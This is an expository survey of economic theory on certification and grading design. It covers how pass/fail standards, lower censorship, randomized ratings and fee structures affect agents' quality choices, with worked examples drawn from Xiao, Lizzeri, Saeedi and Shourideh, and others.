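An agent who raises quality from 0.2 to 0.4 earns an extra 0.25, which is more than the extra quality is worth. The same is true of an agent who raises it from 0.6 to 0.8, but one who raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 earns only an extra 0.04.

In general, if the certifier publishes quality q with probability p(q) and a bare pass pays m, expected pay is p(q)q + [1 − p(q)]m. It rises with quality at the rate

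p(q) + p′(q)(q − m).

If the odds of publication are fixed, the second term is zero and the rate is p, so the lottery weakens everyone's incentive to make an effort. To push the rate above 1, the certifier has to make publication less likely as quality rises towards m and more likely as it rises beyond m. Weak agents then work partly to be mistaken for someone better, while strong agents work partly to avoid being mistaken for someone worse, which Xiao calls a carrot and a stick.

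Chance also lets the certifier raise the minimum standard. With quadratic costs, an agent of ability 0.1 will meet a standard of at most 0.2 if the rating doesn't use chance. If the certifier publishes the exact quality of work at the standard only half the time, and otherwise reports just a pass, which pays 0.5, the same agent will meet a standard of up to 0.28.

### The limit on what chance can do

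In the table, the two large steps in pay make the middle one smaller. Over the whole range, pay rises by 0.54 while quality rises by 0.60. No choice of odds can avoid this, because the lottery only moves pay between agents.

Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, express the limit by comparing two lists. One gives the pay each agent would get if the market saw everything the certifier sees, and the other gives the pay each agent expects before the rating comes out. The second list must have the same average as the first and must be no more spread out. In Xiao's model the first list is simply quality, and the condition is that the quality schedule must majorise the expected pay schedule. Write w(x) for the expected pay of an agent of ability x. Then for every ability θ,

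∫ w(x)f(x) dx ≤ ∫ q(x)f(x) dx,

where both integrals run from θ to the highest ability, and the two sides are equal when θ is the lowest ability. In words, the agents above any given ability cannot together earn more than their combined quality, and the population as a whole earns exactly its combined quality.

Suppose two equally large groups have qualities of 0.4 and 1.0. If the certifier publishes every result, they earn 0.4 and 1.0. If it publishes half the results at random and gives everyone else a bare pass worth 0.7, they earn 0.55 and 0.85 on average. The certifier could not make them earn 0.3 and 1.1, although the average would still be 0.7. To earn 1.1, the stronger group would need a result that employers associate with quality above 1.0, but nobody supplies that much, and sharing a result with the weaker group lowers the stronger group's pay.

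With only two groups, chance can narrow the gap in pay but never widen it. To widen it, the certifier needs agents in between to take the loss. The four-group example passes the test at every point: the top group earns 0.77 against a quality of 0.80, the top two together earn 1.29 against 1.40, the top three 1.77 against 1.80, and all four 2.00 against 2.00.

Xiao proves that the condition is also sufficient. If agents are willing to choose the intended qualities at the intended expected pay, and the quality schedule majorises the pay schedule, some rating produces exactly that outcome. This makes the certifier's problem much simpler, because the certifier can choose two curves, one for quality and one for expected pay, instead of searching through all possible lotteries. It also implies that the certifier gains nothing by letting agents choose from a menu of tests.

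The link with delegation, which helped with deterministic ratings, does not hold for ratings that use chance. A superior who delegates by lottery randomises what the subordinate ends up doing, whereas a certifier who uses a lottery randomises only what employers see, and the agent still chooses a definite quality and bears its full cost.

### Doubts about mixing

Rodina and Farragut also found that random grades can induce higher investment than deterministic ones, a result they described as perhaps surprising. They showed this with an example that used a different cost function from Xiao's, and the example does not establish how often chance helps.

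It is surprising that chance can help, given results from other models. *Sorting and Grading* (2022) treats an intermediate grading rule as a hidden lottery over three simpler rules, one of which reveals nothing. A student's gain from extra effort under the lottery is a weighted average of the gains under the three rules. The uninformative rule gives no gain, so at least one of the other two must induce more effort than the lottery. Lotteries also do no better than a pass mark in the selection model of Augias and Perez-Richet, or when all agents have the same ability.

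The averaging argument is weaker when one rating must serve agents of very different ability. *Sorting and Grading* itself finds that different groups of students may respond best to different rules. A certifier that cannot give each group its own rule might gain by weakening incentives for a small group to strengthen them for larger ones. Whether it gains depends on the size of each group, and so again on the shape of the ability density.

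### When chance adds nothing

Xiao gives conditions under which a certifier that maximises average quality can ignore lotteries altogether.

- If the ability density is log-concave, lower censorship is at least as good as any other rating, with or without chance.
- If the density rises throughout, a pass/fail test is also at least as good as any other rating.
- More generally, lower censorship is best if the density is single-peaked and its elasticity, −θf′(θ)/f(θ), never decreases over the range where the density falls.

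A density is log-concave if its logarithm curves downwards or is straight. This means that as ability rises in equal steps, the ratio of each density value to the one before never increases. The density 2(1 − θ), for example, takes the values 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.4 at abilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so the ratios are 0.75, 0.67 and 0.50. The normal, uniform and exponential densities are also log-concave.

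The elasticity is the percentage by which the density falls when ability rises by 1%. At ability 0.5, the density 2(1 − θ) has an elasticity of 1, so agents with 1% more ability are about 1% less common. At ability 0.8, the elasticity is 4. The check here uses doublings of ability instead of equal steps. Wherever the density is falling, it must fall by at least as large a proportion with each doubling as it did with the previous one.

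This second condition is easier to satisfy. Power laws, which economists often use to model incomes and firm sizes, have long upper tails and are not log-concave. But they barely satisfy this condition, because each doubling of the variable cuts the density by the same proportion. Lognormal distributions also satisfy it.

All four densities in the previous section's table are log-concave, so no rating can do better than the table's figures for lower censorship. A certifier facing one of those populations therefore gains nothing from a rating that uses chance.

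Some populations with several peaks also have no use for one. Xiao shows that a pass/fail test is best among all ratings if its cutoff ability meets a condition on averages: the density at the cutoff must be at least the average density between it and any lower ability, and at most the average density between it and any higher one. (The standard must also be high enough that nobody wants to exceed it.)

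### When every best rating uses chance

Xiao's other result covers populations in which the elasticity condition fails. If the best deterministic rating reveals exact quality over some range of abilities, and the elasticity of the density decreases somewhere in that range, then every optimal rating uses chance.

To see why, suppose the certifier starts with a rating that reveals everything in the range, then uses a lottery to raise expected pay slightly for agents around one ability and lower it by the same total amount for agents around a higher ability. It cannot shift pay the other way, because the more able agents would then earn more than their combined quality. Raising pay at one level of quality leads agents just below that level to improve their quality and agents just above it to reduce theirs. Lowering pay at a level has the opposite effect, so agents just below it reduce their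 quality and agents just above it improve theirs.

The certifier therefore wants to raise pay where the density falls steeply, because many more agents are just below than just above, and to lower pay where the density is flatter. Xiao's proof yields an exact measure. For a small shift, the change in average quality is the amount of pay shifted per agent, multiplied by

elasticity at the lower ability − elasticity at the higher ability.

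With the density 2(1 − θ), the elasticity is 0.11 at ability 0.1 and 1 at ability 0.5, so shifting 0.001 of pay from the higher group to the lower one reduces average quality by about 0.0009. Such a shift raises average quality only if the elasticity is lower at the higher ability. For that, the density must drop sharply at first and then level off faster than a power law, leaving relatively few agents in the middle compared with the bottom and the top.

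Neither of Xiao's results shows whether a lottery would help when the elasticity decreases only among agents who bunch at the minimum standard.

### Xiao's example

Xiao works out the best rating in full for one such population. Costs are quadratic, abilities run from 0.01 to 1, and the density is

f(θ) = Cθ^(−1/2)e^(θ/2),

with C about 0.46. The density is 4.6 at the lowest ability, 1.5 at ability 0.1, 0.83 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 1. It falls throughout, but its elasticity is (1 − θ)/2, which also falls throughout. Each doubling of ability from 0.1 to 0.8 cuts the density by a smaller proportion than the last: 26%, then 22%, then 14%.

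If ratings don't use chance, the certifier does best by setting a standard of 0.02, which everyone meets, and publishing exact quality above it. Almost everyone then supplies the same quality as under full disclosure, and average quality is 0.4144.

The best rating that uses chance has a standard of 0.038, nearly twice as high. Agents who miss it fail. Those who meet it either have their quality published or get only a pass, which employers value at about 0.24. The probability of publication is about 83% at the standard, falls to about 80% as quality rises, and then rises to 100% at a quality of 1.009. The formulas in Xiao's paper give the following choices.

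| Ability | Quality without chance | Quality with chance | Expected pay with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.038 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.083 | 0.114 |
| 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.344 | 0.327 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.706 |
| 0.85 | 0.850 | 1.009 | 1.009 |
| 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.009 | 1.009 |

The weakest agents meet the higher standard because doing so earns them almost twice what their quality is worth. The agent of ability 0.01 spends all 0.072 of its earnings on reaching the standard, so it keeps nothing, as it does under the deterministic rating.

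Near the top of the quality range, agents work harder because better quality also makes the certifier less likely to report only a pass. Just below a quality of 1.009, an extra 0.01 of quality raises expected pay by about 0.012. Above 1.009, the certifier always publishes the exact quality, so the same improvement raises pay by only 0.01, and everyone with ability above about 0.845 chooses a quality of 1.009.

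Agents between these groups, with abilities from about 0.05 to 0.63, supply lower quality than before. They make up about 61% of the population, so most agents reduce their quality under the rating that maximises average quality. Each of them reduces it only slightly, while an agent of ability 0.85 raises it by 0.159.

Adding chance to the rating raises the payoffs of agents with ability below about 0.27, apart from the very weakest, and lowers the payoffs of those above. An agent of ability 0.1 keeps 0.079 after costs, up from 0.050, because that agent earns more for less work under the lottery. An agent of ability 0.4 keeps 0.179, down from 0.200. Total surplus is lower than without chance.

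Average quality rises only slightly, from 0.4144 to 0.4159 (0.37%), because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Improvements at the two ends add about 0.023, nearly all of it from the top, and reductions in the middle subtract about 0.022.

### A population where chance matters more

The small gain is not a general ceiling. Xiao also constructs a case with the same costs and the same range of abilities but the density

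f(θ) = Z[0.005 + e^(−100(θ − 0.01))],

where Z is about 66.9. This describes a population in two parts. About two thirds of agents have very little ability, mostly between 0.01 and 0.05. The other third are spread evenly over the whole range up to 1.

The best deterministic rating again sets a standard of 0.02, and average quality is 0.183. Xiao's lottery raises the standard to 0.033 and publishes exact quality only about 30% of the time for agents who just meet it. The chance of publication rises steadily with quality, to about two thirds at a quality of 0.46 and 100% at 1.10. Agents who pass without having their exact quality published receive about 0.065.

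Average quality rises to 0.203, a gain of 10.69%. Agents with abilities between about 0.03 and 0.54 supply less than before, but there are few of them. The weakest agents raise their quality from 0.02 to 0.033, which accounts for a noticeable part of the gain because there are so many of them. Agents above 0.54 contribute more. Xiao does not show that this lottery is the best one for the population, so a larger gain may be possible.

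The two populations differ in how abruptly the density levels off. In the first, the density falls gradually and the middle is only slightly short of agents. In the second, it falls by more than 99% between abilities of 0.01 and 0.1 and is nearly flat above that. A trade might have the second distribution if most entrants had no training and a minority had varied amounts of it. A school that admits students from one broad population is unlikely to.

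### Could a certifier run the lottery?

Certification already involves chance, and Xiao gives random sampling and inspection as examples. Xiao also suggests two ways to add chance deliberately. A certifier could give every compliant product a seal of approval but publish the detailed assessments of only some, chosen at random. An examiner could draw the pass mark at random and keep it secret until the students have sat the exam.

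As with other ratings, a certifier that cares only about quality has no reason to cheat on such a lottery. A school that wants high pay for its graduates might be more tempted, but Xiao notes that it also gains nothing by cheating if it keeps the overall frequency of each result the same. If it gives one graduate a better result, it must give another a worse one, so total pay does not change.

This argument leaves out the interests of the people who run the draw. In Xiao's worked example, an agent of ability 0.5 supplies a quality of about 0.457 and earns that much if the certifier publishes it, but only 0.24 otherwise. An official who could influence the draw could therefore sell favorable results. An agent who lost the draw could not prove that the certifier had broken its promise, as an agent could who met the standard under a deterministic rule and still failed. Outsiders would need many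 results, along with the qualities behind them, to detect a bias. A public draw would help, but the certifier would still have to set different odds for different qualities and convince people that it had measured quality honestly.

The model assumes that agents care only about expected pay, and the case would be weaker still if they disliked risk. The agent in the example spends 0.209 on quality and keeps 0.248 after a good draw but only 0.031 after a bad one. If that risk made agents in the upper half of the population even slightly less willing to work, it could easily cancel a gain of 0.37%.

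To determine whether a lottery helps at all, the certifier must also know how the steepness of the density changes with ability. Rough counts are enough to set a minimum standard but not to measure these changes. Even data on a few hundred students would rarely show them reliably.

Lastly, the certifier has to stop agents from revealing what it has withheld. Agents with an ordinary pass have all supplied the same quality, so they have nothing to add. Agents with a bare pass from a lottery differ in quality, and those above the group's average would like to show employers their full assessments. If they did, employers would pay less to agents who showed only a pass, and the next-best agents would then want to show their assessments too. The certifier would therefore need to keep the assessments from the agents as well, or make sure that agents had no credible way to share them.

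## What the certifier wants

Two ratings can produce the same average quality at different costs to the agents. Suppose costs are quadratic and abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Full disclosure and a pass/fail test with a standard of 1 then both give an average quality of 0.5, so a certifier that cares only about quality has no reason to prefer either. But the agents' average cost is 0.25 under full disclosure and 0.347 under the test. Average quality minus average cost is therefore 0.25 under full disclosure and 0.153 under the test.

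Agents spend more in total under the test because the abler half of the population has to supply all the quality. These agents have lower costs, but each additional unit of quality costs more than the last, which outweighs their advantage. For example, an agent of ability 0.5 supplies twice as much quality under the test as under full disclosure and spends four times as much on it.

### Counting part of the agents' costs

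Between a certifier that ignores agents' costs and one that counts them in full, there are many that count them in part. Xiao describes such a certifier as maximising the average of

q − α c(q)/θ,

where α is the share of agents' costs that the certifier takes into account. At α = 0 it cares only about quality. At α = 1 it maximises surplus, and full disclosure is best. In the example above, full disclosure is worth 0.5 − 0.25α and the test is worth 0.5 − 0.347α, so the tie ends as soon as α rises above zero.

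Average pay equals average quality, so this objective is the same as (1 − α) times average quality plus α times what agents keep on average. Xiao's examples are a school that maximises tuition revenue and a certifier that cares about firms' profits as well as the quality of their products.

One reason to choose an α below 1 is that quality can benefit people who do not pay for it. Suppose each unit of quality is worth 1 to employers and e to everyone else. A certifier that counts all benefits and costs then maximises (1 + e)q − c(q)/θ, which leads to the same choices as α = 1/(1 + e). If outsiders gain as much as employers, α is one half. The same formula applies when students are short-sighted, a concern of Betts and Costrell. If students value a dollar of future pay at 80 cents, a school that takes the view of their adult selves should set α at 0.8, with costs measured as the students see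 them.

### The virtual density

Xiao reduces this problem to the simpler one of maximising average quality, using the area rule from the first section. Under a deterministic rating, an agent's payoff is the area under the curve of quality against ability, up to that agent's ability, divided by that ability.

Raising the curve at ability x therefore has two effects. It adds to the quality of agents with ability x, and there are f(x) of them. It also adds to the area for every agent above x, because they can do whatever the agent at x does at a lower cost. An agent of ability θ gains 1/θ for each unit of added area. Weighting the first effect by 1 − α and the second by α gives

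φ(x) = (1 − α)f(x) + α ∫ f(θ)/θ dθ,

where the integral runs from x to the highest ability. Xiao calls φ the virtual density. The certifier's objective equals the integral of φ(x)q(x), just as average quality is the integral of f(x)q(x).

A certifier choosing among deterministic ratings can therefore use the previous section's rules with φ in place of f. For example, a pass/fail test is best if φ rises throughout, and a standard that everybody meets is best if φ falls throughout.

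The integral in the formula shrinks as x rises, because fewer agents are above x. A larger α gives the integral more weight, which favours disclosure. When abilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, f is constant and φ falls as x rises for every positive α, so full disclosure is the best deterministic rating.

### When able agents are common

A population with many able agents gives a pass/fail test a better chance. With the density f = 2θ on [0, 1], the integral is 2(1 − x), and the virtual density is

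φ(θ) = 2α + 2θ(1 − 2α).

This is a straight line that rises if α is below one half, is flat at one half and falls above it. A pass/fail test is therefore best for a certifier that counts less than half of agents' costs, and full disclosure is best for one that counts more than half. At one half, φ equals 1 everywhere, so lower censorship gives the same result for every standard from 0 to 1.

In the quadratic case, a test with cutoff ability x is worth 2x(1 − x)[1 + (1 − 2α)x]. The table compares average quality minus α times average cost under the best test and under full disclosure.

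| Share of costs counted, α | Standard for the best test | Value of the best test | Value of full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.155 | 0.770 | 0.667 |
| 0.25 | 1.097 | 0.631 | 0.583 |
| 0.4 | 1.045 | 0.551 | 0.533 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.75 | 0.845 | 0.385 | 0.417 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.296 | 0.333 |

When α = 1, the virtual density is 2(1 − θ), so a certifier that counts all of this high-ability population's costs faces the same choice as one that maximises quality in a population where talent is scarce.

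The best policy changes abruptly at α = 0.5, from failing about a quarter of the agents just below that point to failing nobody just above it. A mistake about α near this point matters little to the certifier because the two policies are nearly tied (at α = 0.45, the best test is ahead by less than 0.01). The mistake matters more to agents, who keep 0.25 on average with a standard of 1 and 0.33 under full disclosure.

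For densities proportional to θ^(a−1), the best choice switches from a pass/fail test to full disclosure at α = 1 − 1/a, whatever the cost function. For the density 2θ, a = 2 and the switch comes at α = 1/2. If a = 10, nearly everyone is close to the top, and a test remains best until the certifier counts 90% of agents' costs. In terms of benefits to outsiders, a test is best when a = 2 only if outsiders gain more from quality than employers do. When a = 10, it is best if outsiders gain just over 11% as much as employers.

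### How the best standard falls

A certifier that counts more of the agents' costs never has reason to set a stricter standard. The value of lower censorship is (1 − α) times average quality plus α times agents' payoffs. A stricter standard removes some of the agents' options, so it cannot increase their payoffs. If a certifier finds a lower standard at least as good as a higher one, giving agents' payoffs more weight can only strengthen that preference.

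Xiao's full result also shows that if the elasticity of the density never decreases over the whole range of abilities, lower censorship is the best rating for every α below 1, even when the certifier can randomize. The best standard then falls or stays the same as α rises. If several standards tie for best, this holds for both the lowest and the highest of them.

With the triangular density from the earlier table and quadratic costs, the best standard falls gradually at first, from 0.773 at α = 0 to 0.709 at α = 0.25 and 0.633 at α = 0.4. When α is above one half, the virtual density decreases throughout and full disclosure is best.

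The standard that everybody meets remains the best choice up to a much higher α. When abilities are spread evenly from 0.2 to 1, every agent passes a standard of 0.4, and this standard is best until α reaches about 0.72. The certifier should then lower it gradually, to 0.3 at α = 0.82 and towards 0.2 as α approaches 1. A slightly binding standard is worth having at any α below 1 because the weakest agents would otherwise choose the quality that suits them best, and a small increase from there leaves them almost as well off.

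### Favouring the less able

The weight α applies equally to every agent's costs, but a certifier may care more about some agents than others. In Costrell's model, egalitarian policymakers lower the pass mark. Xiao shows that a certifier with such preferences may also have a reason to randomise, even in a population where a quality maximiser would not.

In Xiao's example, the certifier values quality q from an agent of ability θ at q/θ, so a given improvement counts twice as much from an agent with half the ability. Every optimal rating then involves randomness if the density is decreasing but not log-concave over the range where the best deterministic rating reveals exact quality. Power laws meet this condition.

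When the density is proportional to 1/θ², its elasticity is 2 at every ability. A lottery that shifts a little pay from agents around ability 0.8 to agents around 0.4 then has no first-order effect on average quality, because the gains and losses cancel. But it raises the weighted total by about 0.0025 for each 0.001 of pay shifted per agent. Around 0.4, the agents who raise their quality are slightly less able than those who lower it, so they get more weight. The reverse happens around 0.8, but the weights change less there.

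The virtual density includes the extra weight on weaker agents, but it does not determine the answer in this case because the limit on shifting pay still depends on the actual number of agents at each ability.

### A certifier that wants revenue

Many certifiers charge for their ratings and want to make a profit. If sellers cannot change their quality, such a certifier may tell buyers almost nothing. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard. It can still capture a large share of the surplus.

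Suppose product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, sellers know the quality of their own products, and buyers pay the quality they expect. A certifier charges a flat fee of 0.49 and certifies every product whose seller pays. If buyers assume that an uncertified product is worthless, every seller pays the fee, because a certified product sells for the average quality of 0.50. The certifier collects nearly all the value in the market without telling buyers anything about the products.

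Publishing exact quality for a flat fee would earn the certifier much less. Low-quality sellers would not pay, and buyers would value uncertified products at the average quality of those sellers. With a fee of 0.25, only sellers with quality above 0.5 would pay. The certifier's revenue would be 0.125, the most it could earn this way.

A minimal standard helps when some products are worth less to buyers than to their owners, because the certifier then needs to keep those products from being sold. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification*, quote Lizzeri's remark that the certifier reveals "only the minimal amount necessary to induce efficient trading behavior".

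Pollrich and Strausz also show that the certifier withholds exact quality because it charges a flat fee. A certifier that can charge according to the result can publish exact quality and take the whole gain from each seller. In the example, it would charge a seller of quality 0.8 a fee of 0.8 and collect 0.50 on average. More generally, they show that requiring flat fees leaves the certifier's profit and the efficiency of trade unchanged but makes the market less transparent. Regulators who want flat fees to discourage inflated ratings may therefore get vaguer ratings.

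### How secure is the silent monopolist?

The certifier profits because buyers think badly of sellers who refuse the test. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) points out that in Lizzeri's model a refusal looks bad because sellers know their quality. If sellers knew no more than buyers, a refusal would reveal nothing about quality, so the certifier would earn no profit.

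Even with informed sellers, the example above depends on buyers' expectations. If buyers assume an uncertified product is average, it sells for 0.50, and no seller pays 0.49 for a certificate. Both this belief and the one in the example are consistent with how sellers respond to them, so the certifier cannot count on buyers holding the one that earns it a profit.

More recent work studies the revenue a certifier can guarantee, and securing it can involve a lot of disclosure. In *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026), a landowner and the possible buyers all think there is a three-quarters chance that a plot is stable enough to build on. Stable land is worth 1 and unstable land is worth nothing. The owner can buy a report from an engineer without the buyers knowing and can hide a bad result. If the engineer sells a single accurate report, the owner is certain to buy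 it only at a price below 3/16, or about 0.19.

Suppose instead that the engineer sells separate reports on sinkholes and soil compaction, and that a good result on either one proves the land stable. The engineer can charge almost 1/8 for each and be sure of selling both, for a total of nearly 0.25. Splitting the evidence further raises the guaranteed revenue towards about 0.35. Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel prove that any sequence of tests that reaches the maximum guarantee reveals the asset's value in the limit.

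A monopoly certifier may also reveal a lot if buyers can use the information. In *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz 2026), buyers decide how much of a product to buy, and sellers know only the chance that their quality is high. In the running example, the certifier earns 1/4 by offering an uninformative certificate at a single price. If it instead offers that certificate at many prices and buyers see which one a seller chooses, they can infer the seller's private information, and the certifier earns 1/3. The certifier still does not test the products to learn more, although full knowledge of quality would raise total surplus to 1/2.

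Lizzeri shows that competition between certifiers can also lead to full revelation. In the simple example, the seller with the best product keeps 0.01 after paying the silent certifier. A rival that publishes exact quality for a fee of 0.20 could leave that seller with 0.80. As the best sellers leave, the silent certifier's certificate becomes less valuable, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to leave too.

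A certifier may use vague ratings to inform the public rather than to make money. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* summarizes *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) as finding that coarse grades can inform the public better than exact ones, because they attract middling sellers who would avoid an exact rating.

### When sellers choose their quality

Lizzeri's uninformative certificate stops working if sellers must pay to produce quality. If every seller gets the same certificate, none has a reason to supply quality above zero. Buyers expect this, so they pay nothing for a certified product, and sellers pay nothing for the certificate. Pollrich and Wagner (2013) observe in *Informational opacity and honest certification* that the certifier must now reveal information to create an incentive for quality.

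In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) found that in this case a certifier increases efficiency and strengthens sellers' incentives to provide quality, but quality remains lower than it would be if buyers had full information. The certifier can maximize its profit in many ways, from full disclosure to partial, noisy disclosure.

In Pollrich and Wagner's model, quality is too low because the certifier's fee reduces the producer's reward for investing. The producer's investment e is the probability that the product turns out to be good. A good product is worth 1 and a bad one nothing. If investing costs e², the producer invests 0.5 when an accurate test is free. A monopoly certifier charges 0.5 for each good product, which halves the reward for success and cuts the investment to 0.25. A lower fee would encourage more investment, but the certifier would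 earn less from each good product.

When agents differ in ability, the certifier also has to consider what the stronger ones can earn by copying the weaker ones. Xiao gives a formula for the quality that a certifier interested only in revenue induces when its fees can depend on the result:

c′(q) = θ²/(θ + h(θ)), where h(θ) = [1 − F(θ)]/f(θ).

The formula requires that h never rise with ability. Under full disclosure without fees, c′(q) would equal θ. The certifier holds quality below that level for everyone except the most able agent. If it asked more of a weak agent, every stronger agent could supply the same quality at a lower cost, and the certifier would have to let those agents keep more of the surplus. A single large buyer faces the same problem with its suppliers. *A monopolistic market for certification* (Albano and Lizzeri, 1997), an earlier version of their work, shows that the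 certifier induces exactly the quality such a buyer would choose.

If costs are quadratic and abilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the formula gives quality θ² instead of θ. The table compares this outcome with some simpler policies.

| Policy | Average quality | Certifier's revenue | What agents keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass/fail test at 0.5, flat fee of 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.038 |
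| Exact quality, flat fee of 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Monopolist's best policy | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.042 |
| Exact quality, no fee | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 |

The monopolist can carry out its best policy with full disclosure. It publishes every quality q and charges a fee of q − (2/3)q^1.5. An agent of ability 0.8 then supplies quality 0.64, pays a fee of 0.30 and keeps 0.085 after costs.

The certifier can produce the same outcome with a flat fee of one sixth and a noisy rating. It publishes the exact quality of some agents and reports only that the others took the test. The chance of publication rises from a third at the lowest quality to 78% at the highest, and agents whose quality is not published each earn 0.25. At every quality, expected net pay is the same as under the fee schedule, so agents make the same choices.

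In Albano and Lizzeri's model, disclosure therefore ranges from full to noisy depending on the fees that the certifier can charge. Flat fees lead to vague ratings in both of Lizzeri's settings. When quality is fixed, the certifier can pool almost everyone because the total value of the products stays the same. But when agents choose quality, pooling everyone would destroy that value, so the rating must still reward improvement.

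If the monopolist cannot vary its fee with the result or randomize its ratings, its revenue falls to 0.125. Xiao reports that a pass/fail test then earns as much as any deterministic rating, but in this example exact reporting earns the same. A flat fee cannot exceed what the weakest paying agent will pay. That agent has ability 0.5 and can supply its preferred quality of 0.5 under either rating. Stronger agents supply higher quality under exact reporting, so a regulator that required it could raise average quality from 0.250 to 0.375 without reducing the certifier's revenue.

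The need to resist bribes can also affect which of the equally profitable policies a certifier chooses. Pollrich and Wagner consider a certifier that might sell good certificates for bribes and would lose its customers' trust if they found out. Noisy ratings reduce the difference in value between certificates, so producers will pay less in bribes for a better one. A certifier that cares enough about its future income can publish exact results and still resist bribes, but a less patient one may need a noisy rating to stay credible.

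## What changes with luck, costly certification or competition for rank

A student can prepare well and still fail through bad luck. Xiao's model rules this out, so employers pay nothing to agents who fail. When luck affects results, a fail is weaker evidence that an agent gave up. This narrows the pay gap between passing and failing, which is what motivates agents to meet the standard.

### Luck in the results

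Suppose every agent has the same ability, effort a costs a²/2, and quality is 2 plus effort plus luck. Luck follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Employers can work out how much effort everyone makes, since everyone faces the same choice, but they can no longer infer an agent's exact quality from a pass. They pay each agent who passes the average quality of all who pass. They still pay agents who fail a good deal, because those agents worked as hard as the others and were merely unlucky.

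Under full disclosure, an extra unit of effort raises expected pay by one unit, so agents choose an effort of 1. The best pass/fail test is one that half the agents pass. A pass then pays 3.43 and a fail pays 1.84. An extra 0.01 of effort raises the chance of passing by 0.4 percentage points, which is worth only 0.0064, so agents stop at an effort of 0.64. Three grades can raise effort to 0.81, and five to 0.92. Without luck, identical agents produced twice as much quality under the best pass/fail test as under full disclosure.

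In the 2026 version of their paper, Saeedi and Shourideh prove that no rating gets more effort than full disclosure if better results are stronger evidence of effort. Economists call this condition monotone likelihood ratios. If a little extra effort makes a score of 80 about 5% more likely, for instance, it must make a score of 90 more likely by at least 5%. The proof starts from the agent's reward for a little more effort, which is a covariance:

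Cov( p(y), g_a(y|a)/g(y|a) ).

Here p(y) is the pay that an agent with result y expects before the rating comes out, g(y|a) is the density of results at effort a, and g_a is its rate of change with effort. The ratio g_a/g is the percentage change in the likelihood of each result as effort changes. When a certifier hides detail, agents with different results get the same average pay, which makes p(y) flatter. If the ratio rises with y, a flatter p(y) means a lower covariance and a weaker reward for effort.

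The finding covers ratings under which a better outcome never lowers expected pay. For these ratings, and under mild conditions on the luck, a certifier also gains nothing by deliberately adding randomness.

Xiao's results depend on differences in ability, which the theorem leaves out. If some agents had given up and others had been unlucky, employers would pay those who failed less than in the example, and a pass mark would motivate people more. The advantage of full disclosure should therefore be smaller when ability also varies.

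### Effort that changes the risk

More effort sometimes makes both very good and very bad results more likely. A research team that attempts something harder may achieve a breakthrough or end up with nothing. Saeedi and Shourideh show that a certifier can get the most effort in such cases by using lower censorship, because hiding the worst results removes a penalty for trying.

In one of the paper's examples, the mean and standard deviation of the result both equal effort, a, which costs the agent a²/2. Full disclosure again leads to an effort of 1. If the certifier reports the worst 56% of results as a single group and reveals the rest exactly, effort rises to about 1.22. Under a pass/fail test, effort is at most about 0.91, because the test also hides the outstanding results that extra effort makes more likely.

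Maintenance work is the opposite case, because a careful mechanic has fewer disasters but also fewer exceptionally good results. Outstanding results are therefore weak evidence of care, and the certifier does best by revealing poor results exactly and grouping the good ones together.

Lower censorship thus reappears, but here it protects agents from the consequences of a bad draw, whereas in Xiao's model it pushes them to reach the standard by denying them any pay below it. To use both arguments, a certifier would need to know whether poor results in its field come mostly from people who gave up or from people who took a risk.

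### Inflated scores and disadvantaged students

Agents can also raise their scores without raising quality, as when a seller buys favourable reviews. Saeedi and Shourideh extend their model to agents who divide their time between productive effort and this kind of window dressing, which is worthless to buyers. If both activities change the distribution of scores in the same way, no rating can reward one without rewarding the other. If they change it differently, hiding part of the range of scores can help, even when higher scores are stronger evidence of each activity.

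Suppose study raises the average score and spreads scores out, because it helps some students more than others, while exam drill adds the same few points to every score. If raising the average through drill takes less effort, a rating that just rewards higher scores produces too much drill. The certifier can correct this by hiding low scores and revealing high ones, which rewards a wide spread and so favours study. If drill spreads scores out more than study does, the best rating groups the high scores together. For a broad family of score distributions, the certifier can do no better than to hide one end of the range.

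The best disclosure rule changes when the certifier wants to help disadvantaged students. In another of the paper's examples, effort is one and a half times as costly for half the students as for the rest, and the certifier cares only about that disadvantaged half. It should give everyone between roughly the 6th and 71st percentiles the same grade and reveal scores at both ends. If effort is two and a half times as costly for them, the shared grade covers roughly the 1st to 78th percentiles. Sharing a grade narrows the pay gap between the groups. Very low scores stay visible because they are such strong evidence of low effort that hiding them would weaken incentives too much.

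### Pass marks on an imprecise exam

Bertola studies how people prepare for tests like the one for a driving licence when the examiner measures performance with error. The format of these tests is usually fixed, and the reward for passing does not depend on what the market infers from a pass.

Suppose passing is worth 1 and a performance of x costs x². If the exam were perfectly accurate, candidates would meet any pass mark up to 1. The table shows their best response when the exam's error follows a bell curve.

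| Pass mark | Standard deviation of the error | Performance | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 73% |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | almost 0 | almost 0% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 90% |

Candidates who expect to pass aim above the pass mark for safety, so a moderate mark gets more from them than it requires. But this margin takes a lot of effort, and when the mark rises from 0.70 to 0.75, they stop preparing almost entirely. The examiner can set the higher mark only with a more accurate exam.

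Greater accuracy can also reduce preparation. With a fixed pass mark and bell-curve errors, candidates who aim above the mark prepare more as accuracy improves, until their chance of passing reaches about 84%. After that, further improvements lead them to prepare less because they have less bad luck to guard against. If accuracy is fixed and performance responds smoothly to the mark, the examiner gets the most preparation by setting a mark that gives candidates a 50% chance of passing.

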